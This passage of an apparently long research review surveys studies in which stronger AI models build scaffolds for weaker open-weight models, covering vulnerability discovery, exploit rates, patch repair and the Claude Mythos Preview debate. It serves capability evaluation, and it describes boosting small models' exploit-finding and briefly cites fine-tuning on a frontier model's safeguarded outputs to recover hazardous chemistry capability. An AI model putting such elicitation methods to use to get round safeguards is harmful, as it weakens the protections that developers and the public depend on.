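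Builders made far less difference in a study that did not let them take over the task in this way. Lin and colleagues let them revise playbooks, prompts and stored notes, but kept the tools and control code fixed. Seven builders, from the small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B to Opus 4.6, worked for the same three targets. The best and worst builders differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, compared with 31 points in the theory-of-mind study, where builder averages ran from 0.563 to 0.875. Lin and colleagues also found that the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. On SkillsBench, which covers tasks in many fields, Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest average gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

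The contrast between the two studies suggests that a frontier builder's advantage comes more from writing code than from giving advice. However, the studies differ in more than how much freedom the builder had. Lin and colleagues measured small gains for every builder, which left little room for differences between builders, and two of their three targets were strong models that needed little help.

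### Gains that shrink on new tasks

In the theory-of-mind study, accuracy averaged only 0.021 lower on the full test than on the 195 samples. Several studies of longer and more varied tasks found much larger drops.

Wu, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessDev*, had six frontier models build scaffolds for coding, writing, data analysis and online research, starting from a minimal program that scored zero. Each model first ran inside its own scaffold. The best of them, Opus 4.8, averaged 67.8, against 86.2 for mature human-built scaffolds. It beat the human reference on writing and data analysis but fell far behind on research, at 52.4% to 92.2%. Models then revised their scaffolds over ten rounds, using feedback from a set of visible tasks. The changes in score, in points, were:

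| Builder | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks, builder as target | Held-out tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

The two models with the largest visible gains kept only a small part of them on held-out tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target, three of the four revised scaffolds did worse than the versions they replaced. Some first-stage scaffolds also did worse with Gemini. The coding benchmark score for Opus 4.8's scaffold fell from 69.3% to 33.0% when Gemini ran inside it, though some of that drop may be because Gemini is the weaker coder. Qwen's research scaffold improved from 32.3% to 49.9% with Gemini as the target.

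Those builders had tuned their scaffolds to themselves. *HarnessDev* shows that a scaffold made for one model can be a poor guide to what another could do, so a tester who uses a ready-made scaffold may badly underestimate the target. It does not show that a frontier model would fail to help a small one, because the frontier model would normally test its scaffold on that small model, as in the theory-of-mind study.

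*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) found a similar weakness in revision. Frontier models built scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and revised them twice after practising on five games. Over 27 separate attempts, the revisions added 2.80 points on held-out games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Keeping whichever version had scored best on the practice games, instead of the latest, raised the gain to 4.53 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but the result suggests that discarding good versions caused some of the weakness.

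*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the one that concerns testers of open models. Anthropic's Opus 5 used three text-classification datasets to build a scaffold for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers then moved the scaffold to three new datasets and gave it labelled examples from each. With one attempt per question, GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with this scaffold than with a simple one on two of the three new datasets. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer questions with Opus 5's scaffold than with the simple one on all three.

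Kim and colleagues found a cause in the scaffold's code, which set the instructions according to the number and length of the possible labels. On a legal dataset, this rule correctly allowed several answers at once. It also allowed several answers on a set of banking questions that each had only one right answer, and the model lost marks by giving two.

### Scaffolds compared with extra attempts

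Searching for a scaffold takes many trial runs, and a model also does better when it can try a task many times, so a fair test gives both approaches the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues used. Three models each revised their own scaffold over five rounds, and Wang and colleagues compared the result with five independent attempts in the original scaffold.

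Without tests to show which attempts had worked, the models averaged 68.2% on a single attempt in the original scaffold. Revising the scaffold gave 67.4%, while making five attempts and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3%. With tests, five attempts without scaffold revisions solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for five attempts with revisions along the way. On this benchmark, retrying worked slightly better than revising the scaffold for the same effort.

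Retrying must be repeated on every new task, while a good scaffold can be reused. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested reuse, by revising scaffolds on 45 tasks, choosing among them with 10 more, and scoring them on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4-mini lost 1.4. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since one extra success in two runs of 34 tasks raises a model's score by about 1.5 points. But the result casts doubt on larger gains that other researchers have reported on the same tasks they used to search for scaffolds.

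Wang and colleagues suspect that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a scaffold to improve, because a model with a simple command line can already solve most of the tasks within its ability. They found larger gains on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 when it kept refining its play in a fixed scaffold, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller on a second set of games, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The models adapted their scaffolds to each game separately, so these results show what continued rewriting can do on one hard task with detailed feedback, but not whether the scaffolds could be reused on other tasks.

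In all of these tests, each model worked on its own scaffold, so the tests don't measure what a stronger builder adds. The objection about extra attempts is also weak for the theory-of-mind results, because only 3 of the 57 scaffolds built for GPT-5.4-mini took a vote among several answers, and many of the scaffolds answered most questions without calling the model at all.

It does apply to some of the gains that Kim and colleagues measured with Opus 5 as the builder. On the legal dataset, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, the scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy by 25 points and put it 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a simple scaffold. With 64 attempts at each case, the gain shrank to 3 points and the larger model led by 4. The small model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once with the simple scaffold, and with the new one it solved 49 of those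 and 7 others. The new scaffold mostly made the small model succeed more often on cases it could already solve some of the time.

A scaffold can do more than that when it changes what the model sees. One question in a document-search benchmark was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the simple scaffold, Qwen3-8B never retrieved the right page in 128 attempts, because its second search repeated the original question. Opus 5's scaffold made the second search use what the first had found. Qwen3-8B then reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. No number of retries in the simple scaffold seemed likely to achieve this.

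The value of such a scaffold depends on how easily its user can recognise a right answer. A user who has to act on a single answer gains the full 25 points, while one who can easily check answers can often retry instead, and so gains little from a scaffold that only makes success more frequent. Kim and colleagues didn't test a weaker builder, so their results don't show whether the small models could have written equally good scaffolds for themselves.

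## Published results on security, biology and chemistry tasks

In two published security studies, a stronger model built all or part of a scaffold for weaker open-weight models, and those models then scored clearly higher on held-out tasks. Two other results, MetaVul and AgentFlow, seem similar but come mostly from models that built scaffolds for themselves. No public study has tested whether scaffolds built by a stronger model help weaker open-weight models on hazardous biology or chemistry tasks.

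### Audit playbooks written by larger models

The closest match to this report's question is EvoHunt, which *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, and Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.1, which has 744 billion parameters, each served as a builder model and wrote playbooks for finding security flaws in open-source software. The target models were two much smaller open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen3.6-27B uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion but uses only 3 billion per token.

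Each builder began with an empty playbook and worked through 813 security advisories (public notices of known flaws) from 2023 to 2025. For each one, it audited the affected software without seeing the advisory. An evaluator then compared its findings with the advisory, and a reviser edited the playbook to address what had gone wrong. The process tested the old and new versions on the same batch of cases and kept the better one. After 38 accepted revisions, GPT-5.4's playbook was 1,616 lines long and GLM-5.1's was 2,177. People wrote the fixed prompts for this process, but none of the playbooks' content. The two campaigns together took a month and cost about $1,400 in subscriptions.

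The researchers then froze the playbooks and gave them to the Qwen models, which they tested on 371 serious flaws published between January and April 2026:

| Target model | Playbook | Advisories matched | Working exploits | Other serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 (2.4%) | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's | 19 (5.1%) | 17 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's | 24 (6.5%) | 15 | 194 |
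| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 (1.1%) | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's | 7 (1.9%) | 3 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's | 17 (4.6%) | 7 | 162 |

The percentages are match rates. A match means that the model reported the same vulnerable component and root cause as the advisory, whether or not it produced a working exploit. The paper's abstract gives these rates shortly after a rate for working exploits, so they are easy to mistake for exploit rates. An exploit counted as working only if a run demonstrated the flaw's full effect on an isolated copy of the software. By this stricter measure, GLM-5.1's playbook raised the 27B model from 8 exploits to 15 and the A3B model from 4 to 7. GPT-5.4's playbook did not raise the A3B model's exploit count.

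In this study, a stronger model did build a playbook for a weaker one. The results give the total gain from the playbook but not how much of it depended on the builder's strength, because the only baseline is an empty playbook and neither Qwen model wrote one for itself. The Qwen models may have been able to do so. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 improved by 4.6 and 1.6 percentage points respectively with playbooks they had written for themselves, and the 27B model's gain of 4.1 points from GLM-5.1's playbook falls within that range.

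Each Qwen model also received a supplement to the playbook, revised on training cases to address the points where that model failed to follow the procedure. The published rates are for the playbook and supplement together, while the baseline had neither. Some of the gain may therefore come from tailoring the instructions to each model, which is a normal part of building a scaffold but is separate from what the builder learned about auditing.

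Chance is unlikely to explain the rises from 9 matches to 24 and from 4 to 17. But the researchers could afford to develop each playbook only once, so a second attempt could have produced a better or worse one. They describe the results as existence proofs. GPT-5.4 was both one of the builders and the only judge of the findings, although people checked its verdicts on the serious findings for consistency. About a quarter of the software projects in the test had also appeared in training, with different flaws.

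Most of the small models' findings matched no advisory. Some of these were real flaws, but the benchmark credits only one designated flaw per case. Reviewers checked samples of fewer than 30 unmatched findings each and judged 26% false for the 27B model with GLM-5.1's playbook and 65% false for the A3B model. If the 65% figure is roughly right, the A3B model produced about 100 false reports alongside its 17 matches, and a user would have had to filter them out.

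Wang, Ng and colleagues suggest that a user could pay a frontier model once to write the procedure and then run it cheaply on small open models. Their cost estimates support this only modestly. A case cost about $0.80 with the 27B model and $1.60 with GLM-5.1. Divided by the number of matches, that is roughly $12 per matched flaw for the 27B model with GLM-5.1's playbook and $14 for GLM-5.1 itself. The cost per working exploit was about the same for both. The small model's main advantage therefore seems to be that it runs on modest hardware, although these figures are rough because they rely on typical costs per case. A user with the hardware for GLM-5.1 would do better to run it directly, since it matched 36 advisories without a playbook.

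### Why the better playbook came from GLM-5.1

Both target models got fewer matches with GPT-5.4's playbook than with GLM-5.1's. The gap was small for the 27B model (19 versus 24) and could easily be chance, but it was larger for the A3B model (7 versus 17). The 27B model did slightly better on working exploits with GPT-5.4's playbook, so which builder was better depends partly on the measure.

The researchers think the difference comes from how much each playbook left to the agent's judgment. GPT-5.4's relied on the agent to decide which parts of a project deserved attention and when to stop, which a strong model can do but a weak one often can't. GLM-5.1's spelled out more of the procedure and emphasized complete coverage. The target models also adopted the reporting habits of the model that wrote their playbook. Both Qwen models reported fewer findings with GPT-5.4's playbook than with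 none, and more with GLM-5.1's.

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same explanation for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when needed. A strong model may silently supply steps missing from the instructions that a weak model would omit. Lan and colleagues rewrote skills to suit particular weak agents and found significantly higher pass rates across three benchmarks and two model families, and the rewritten skills also helped the strong agent. If this explanation is right, a frontier model's first draft may suit a model like itself, and a builder needs to watch the weaker model at work before it can write well for that model.

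EvoHunt's design can't exclude three other explanations. First, GLM-5.1's playbook may have transferred better because GLM-5.1 was better at this benchmark. With no playbook, it matched 36 advisories, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4. Second, GLM-5.1 developed its playbook in OpenCode, the coding agent the Qwen models also ran in, while GPT-5.4 worked in OpenAI's Codex, so some of GPT-5.4's advice may have suited Codex better. Third, the scoring favours breadth. A model that finds one real flaw and stops gets nothing if the benchmark designated a different one, which would help to explain why GPT-5.4 without a playbook scored below the much smaller 27B model.

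The result is consistent with the rule that a stronger builder is better, but it shows that a model's general reputation is a poor measure of its strength as a builder. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the A3B model gained almost nothing.

GLM-5.1's success also matters for access. Because its weights are public, limiting access to GPT-5.4 would not have prevented the largest gains in matches.

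### A scaffold builder for repairing flaws

A more recent study by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Université Grenoble Alpes gave the builder more freedom and found larger gains, on defensive tasks. The study, *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026), had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 build scaffolds for three open-weight models: Google's Gemma-4-31B and smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In each task, the target model received a program with a known flaw and an input that triggered it, and had to write a patch.

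Opus 5.5 could change the instructions, tools, notes and control code. In each round it read records of the target's successful and failed attempts to repair training flaws, then proposed two sets of changes. A change was kept only if it raised the success rate on 40 separate tasks, and again in fresh runs. Opus 5.5 could read the developers' fixes for the training flaws, so a filter removed changes that named files or functions from those fixes. None of the training projects appear in the three test benchmarks.

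The table gives success rates in percent, first in a plain scaffold with a command line and then in the scaffold that Opus 5.5 built for that model:

| Target model | SEC-bench, 200 tasks | CyberGym-E2E, 41 tasks | PatchBench, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5 → 77.7 | 40.2 → 70.7 | 5.3 → 18.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8 → 40.8 | 4.9 → 17.1 | 0.0 → 10.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5 → 91.8 | 58.7 → 73.9 | 16.0 → 28.3 |

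All nine gains are statistically significant. They are total gains over a plain scaffold, so they don't show how much of the improvement required a builder as strong as Opus 5.5.

In Lbath and colleagues' study, the target model still had to write every patch, whereas in the theory-of-mind study by Qian and colleagues the builder's code often answered the questions itself. The scaffolds mostly helped the models use the ability they already had. Gemma-4-31B tended to get stuck repeating itself, and 45% of its SEC-bench runs in the plain scaffold ended before it had submitted anything. In Opus 5.5's scaffold, that fell to 0.5%. Gemma-4-E4B instead stopped too early, often with a patch it had not properly checked, and its new scaffold made it test and revise its work. Lbath and colleagues conclude that a small model's low score in a plain scaffold does not necessarily reflect its real ability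 to repair flaws.

The scaffolds also compared well with retraining. Reinforcement learning on the same training set of security flaws brought Gemma-4-31B to 57.5% on SEC-bench after 384 training attempts. The scaffold reached 77.7% after 190 attempts, and reinforcement learning needed 1,408 to match that score. Reinforcement learning never significantly improved Gemma-4-E4B, which succeeded so rarely at first that there was almost nothing to reward. A model building a scaffold can still use failed attempts to improve it. Several of the worst-case tests that developers and AISI describe rely on hostile fine-tuning. On these tasks, a test limited to that kind of fine-tuning would have missed most of what Gemma-4-E4B could do.

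ContraFix, which adds lessons from past repairs but does not change the tools or control code, reached 64.3% on SEC-bench with Gemma-4-31B. This fits earlier evidence that builders achieve larger gains by writing code than by giving advice. The ranking was less consistent on the two smaller benchmarks. With the same model, ContraFix scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5's scaffold on PatchBench, but the difference was not significant.

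Even a strong builder made many bad proposals. In the two Gemma builds, the checks rejected the changes from 17 of 22 rounds, and five proposals cut Gemma-4-E4B's success rate by more than 30 points. The whole build for Gemma-4-31B took only 85 minutes of Opus 5.5's working time, but it depended on a quick and reliable way to score each patch.

A patch generally passes if the program builds and the known input no longer triggers the flaw, and only some of the benchmarks also run the project's own tests, so some passing patches may hide the flaw without removing it. Repair also starts from a known flaw, while an attacker usually has to find one, so the gains are weak evidence of how much a scaffold would improve a small model's ability to attack.

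### Models that built for themselves

MetaVul (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) searches for scaffolds that help a model recognise security flaws in code. The model sees one C or C++ function at a time and has no tools. Each flawed function is paired with the developers' fixed version, and the model gets credit only if it flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one, so a model that flags everything scores zero. The search used 202 pairs, and the held-out test used 430 pairs from another dataset, PrimeVul.

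During the search, the builder and the detector were always the same model. Four models each built a scaffold this way, and the researchers then froze the scaffolds and tried each one on a second model. The gains on the held-out pairs, in percentage points, were:

| Model that built for itself | Its own gain | Model that received the scaffold | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | +11.9 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +8.4 |
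| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.8 | GLM-4.7 Flash | +7.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | +8.4 | Opus 5 | +14.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | +5.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | +4.7 |

The paper states the Opus pairing outright, and the other three follow from the order in which it lists the models and gains.

The last row comes closest to a strong model building a scaffold for a weak one, because GLM-5.3 is much newer than GPT-OSS-120B and probably more capable. But GLM-5.3 built the scaffold for itself, without seeing how GPT-OSS-120B behaved, so the 4.7-point gain measures how well a ready-made scaffold transfers to another model. Opus 5.5, which did study GPT-OSS-120B's failures, improved that model's results on repair by 12 to 32 points. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the difference in gains is consistent with what Lbath and colleagues found when they moved scaffolds between models, which is that each model gained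 most from the scaffold built for it.

The largest gain in the table went to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, which nearly tripled its held-out score without a stronger builder. That suggests a stronger builder might add little on this task, although nobody measured it. Opus 4.6 gained much less, but usage limits restricted it to four rounds of revision, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 15. DeepSeek's figure may also be slightly too high, because the search shortlisted five scaffolds for it using the first dataset, and the paper reports the best result from that shortlist. GLM-5.3's shortlist had only one scaffold, so the GPT-OSS-120B result doesn't have this problem.

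In a further test, a scaffold that DeepSeek V4 Flash had built for itself raised the older GPT-4o's score from 71 to 100 correct pairs out of 430, which is still under a quarter. The researchers ran seven of DeepSeek's scaffolds on GPT-4o, completed six of the runs, and highlighted the one with the highest accuracy, so this result also reflects some selection. They leave pairing a smaller detector with a stronger builder to future work.

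AgentFlow's results are more striking and harder to interpret. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses For Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), by Liu, Shou and colleagues, describes how AgentFlow searches for a scaffold made of several cooperating agents and revises it according to how the program under test behaves. The researchers report that it found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Google's bug bounty programme accepted all ten, and two were critical.

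Kimi K2.5 apparently designed the Chrome scaffold that it ran in. *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, quotes the paper as stating that the same model proposes scaffolds, diagnoses them and runs inside them. If so, an open model built the Chrome scaffold for itself, without help from a frontier model. Kimi K2.5 is also a large model, so the result provides little evidence about small ones.

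There is no published baseline for the gain. Summaries of the paper give neither a human comparison nor the number of flaws that Kimi K2.5 would have found using a plain scaffold. They also omit the cost per flaw and the failed searches. The paper's other main result, which does have a baseline, is that AgentFlow raised Opus 4.6's score on TerminalBench-2 from 35.2% to 84.3%, again with the same model building the scaffold and working in it. But some inflation is likely, because the search appears to have used the same 89 tasks as the final score, as Lee and colleagues' search did.

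People have drawn stronger conclusions from AgentFlow than the evidence supports. In *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that the Chrome result was mainly due to the scaffold rather than the raw model. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The evidence does support their claim that the result needed no frontier lab. If Kimi K2.5 built its own scaffold, restricting access to frontier models would not have prevented the result.

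### Finding flaws for defence and for attack

All of these tasks are useful to defenders, and most of the researchers present their work as defensive. EvoHunt led to 28 confirmed reports of flaws in 18 open-source projects, whose maintainers could then fix them. The ten Chrome flaws were reported to Google. An attacker who kept such flaws private could also use them, so getting better at finding flaws can help either side. Getting better at repairing them mostly helps the people who run the software.

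Attackers and defenders also value errors differently, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. MetaVul's scaffolds improved the paired score largely by making the models flag fewer functions. On the full set of 435 pairs, GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 54% of fixed functions to 33%, but the share of real flaws it caught also fell, from 58% to 43%. That trade might suit a defender with too many alerts to read, but not one who wants to find every flaw. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so lower coverage matters less and fewer false leads matter more.

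None of the studies tested a small model on a complete attack. EvoHunt came closest, but its exploits ran on isolated copies of software with known flaws, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce. Even with a playbook from a larger model, the best-performing small model produced 17 working exploits in 371 cases. That would be poor coverage for a defender, but it could be enough for an attacker, depending on how many projects the attacker could try and how many of them were worth attacking.

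### Biology and chemistry

No public study has tested a weaker model on hazardous biology or chemistry tasks with a scaffold that a frontier model built, so there is no total gain or builder increment to report for these tasks.

The closest result is for fine-tuning. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training on a frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap on chemistry tasks for the best of four open-weight models. Fine-tuning can add knowledge that the model lacked, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a scaffold.

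The usual tests leave much of the question open. Zhang describes three automated formats: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and multi-step tasks. For VCT, a well-known question set, virologists with doctorates wrote 322 questions about the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. Other evaluations test whether a model can plan experiments, tell good ideas from poor ones or act as a laboratory assistant. Controlled trials compare how people with and without access to a model perform on a task.

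A higher score on written questions would not show that a scaffold helps anyone do more in a laboratory. A trial with people would be more informative, but it would have to compare the same small model in a plain scaffold and in one built by a frontier model. Nobody has published such a trial, though developers may have run related tests privately. Zhang calls the whole field methodologically immature and notes that it is often unclear how testers carried out their assessments, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what help a tested model had.

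The security results give some reason to expect smaller gains in biology and chemistry. Opus 5.5's scaffolds worked largely by getting models to act on ideas they already had and check the results. Checking is harder when it requires a slow laboratory experiment. A scaffold also can't easily make up for knowledge a model lacks unless the builder writes it in, and frontier developers design safeguards to stop their models from supplying hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues suspected that missing knowledge limited their gains on science questions.

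That reasoning is indirect and applies unevenly. Scientific work also includes planning, searching the literature and analysing data, and a computer can check some of these quickly. A small model that fails at them because it loses track or stops early might improve with a better scaffold, much as Gemma-4-E4B did at repair. Testing a small open model only in a plain scaffold would not show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

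## How far the weaker model limits the result

A scaffold can organise and check a small model's work, but the model still has to do whatever the scaffold's code does not. How much this limits the result was debated publicly in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Several security companies replied that much of this skill lies in the scaffold, and that cheaper models could do similar work inside a good one. If they are right, a frontier model that builds good scaffolds could greatly increase what a small open model can do. If the skill lies mainly in the model, there is a limit to how much even an excellent scaffold can help.

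People designed nearly all the scaffolds discussed here, so the results are only indirect evidence about frontier-assisted elicitation. They show how much a weaker model can do with good help, but not whether a stronger model could provide that help.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, so they could begin securing important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave some independent support to Anthropic's claims about the model, reporting a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

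The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight cheaper models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight identified the flaw from a single prompt that included some background on the code, without using any tools. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. Not all eight were small or open, since they included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a closed Google model.

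Only GPT-OSS-120B fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as secure. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work and that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model.

Fort's argument depends on splitting the work into separate tasks: searching a codebase, spotting a flaw in the right piece of code, sorting real findings from false ones, writing a repair, and building an exploit. A good scaffold would do the searching, so giving a model the right code is a reasonable way to test whether it can spot the flaw. Fort concedes that the models were shown where to look and did not have to build anything that worked, and describes the results as an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The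 models also gave plausible outlines of how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody tested them.

A model's ability to spot flaws is also of little use if it reports them in safe code too. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Of the six models that Fort tested three times, only GPT-OSS-120B recognised the repair every time, and three never did.

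Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models on the same two flaws under more open-ended conditions in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Three were frontier models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two were models Semgrep counts as open (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model received the whole file containing the flaw, with a simple request to find a vulnerability, and tried eight times per flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 runs.

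The models did much better when Semgrep gave them just the relevant function. On the FreeBSD flaw, all three frontier models identified the nature of the problem in every run, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard. The models gave every part of the explanation in only four of 40 runs, and in one of those the model concluded that the code was safe.

These results support part of each side's case. Fort's eight-out-of-eight result clearly depended on giving the models the right code. But the frontier models also failed on whole files, so the failures are stronger evidence that narrowing the search helps than that strong models outperform weak ones. Semgrep likewise concludes that ordinary software should pick out promising code before a model looks at it. The company sells software that can do this, and admits that the result was "not unwelcome".

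### What human-built scaffolds added

In a second test, Fort, in *System Over Model*, let a scaffold do the searching. AISLE built a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through the same sequence of model calls, the last of which re-check each finding. The model never decides where to look and cannot run code. Three open-weight models took both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw. The table shows how many of three runs each model got right, first with a single prompt about one function and then with the scanner working through the whole file:

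| Model | Flaw present, single prompt | Flaw present, scanner | Flaw repaired, single prompt | Flaw repaired, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scanner stopped GPT-OSS-20B from raising false alarms about the repaired code, but it led to one missed detection on a task that was harder because the file was 1,653 lines long. It did not help Qwen3 32B in the same way. Three runs per test are too few to measure either effect well.

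Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the model calls for this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100. But the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

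In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated part of this work with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, which each fit on one consumer graphics card. clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with each model, and neither run reported the target flaw. Gemma-4-31B produced 30 findings, one of which was a real defect, though not the target. GPT-OSS-20B produced 21 findings, also mostly noise.

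Most of the misses turned out to be due to chance. When clearbluejar ran Gemma-4-31B on the flawed file 17 more times, it caught the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20B's finding passed the scanner's checks in 11 of 14 further tries. The false alarms were more persistent, so clearbluejar added another filtering stage that used the same models. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20B's 21 to four. Gemma's original 30 had not included the target flaw, but when clearbluejar gave the filter that finding separately, the filter kept it in all five tries. The models could already recognise the flaw, and a better scaffold made their output more usable. However, the person who designed that improvement already knew the answer and tested it on the same flaw.

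Scaffolds do not help all models equally, even frontier models. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a workflow that splits a file into pieces and has a separate agent examine each one. Vidoc Security designed the workflow, but each model planned how to split the file and so built a small part of its own scaffold.

In Vidoc Security's tests, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. In Semgrep's whole-file test, neither model named the right OpenBSD function as its main finding in any of eight runs. Splitting the file therefore seems to have been enough for Opus 4.6 to find the flaw, but not to have helped GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different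 tools and marked the answers differently. On two other flaws in Vidoc's tests, both models came close but did not identify the problem. Vidoc did not try to build exploits or test any small open models.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives the largest measured effect of changing the scaffold alone. The benchmark contains 144 real examples of one class of access-control flaw, and the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. This fits Iozzo's view that an open model's raw capability is a floor.

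Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model, but its own figures show that the two effects are close in size. With only a standard prompt, models found between 6.7% and 38.2% of the flaws, a factor of 5.7. Semgrep ran the open-weight models only with the standard prompt, so it is unknown whether a better scaffold would have helped them as much as it helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos had one of the worst results on the same benchmark, finding 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%), compared with 16.0% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $4.29 per run and 24.4% for Kimi K3. Mythos ran in Anthropic's scaffold, which looks for many kinds of flaws, and Semgrep used a different method to mark its answers. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is more capable, though it does show how easily a scaffold can hide a strong model's ability.

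### One scaffold, several models

Niels Provos, writing on the APNIC blog, came closest to keeping a good scaffold fixed while changing the model. He wrote a workflow in which a coordinating agent keeps a written record and sends specialised agents to investigate, and refined it after a first attempt needed manual steering. He then ran the same workflow with Opus 4.6 and with the open-weight GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 completed an investigation without steering and found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years.

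The weaker model needed more attempts to succeed. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per run, versus roughly 10 million for Anthropic's models. Because its tokens are cheap, a run still cost about as much as one with Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 (around $30) and much less than one with Opus 4.6 ($150). Provos used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to analyse how serious the flaw was.

Provos also tried a smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, and it could not run the workflow at all. This is direct evidence that a scaffold is useless below some minimum level of ability, though it was only one model and Provos does not describe how it failed. The minimum also depends on the scaffold. The small Qwen models in the EvoHunt study benefited from written playbooks, which are easier for a model to follow than coordinating a team of agents. Provos had designed the workflow for stronger models,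 and a builder that had seen the small model fail might have written something simpler.

### Where weaker models fall behind

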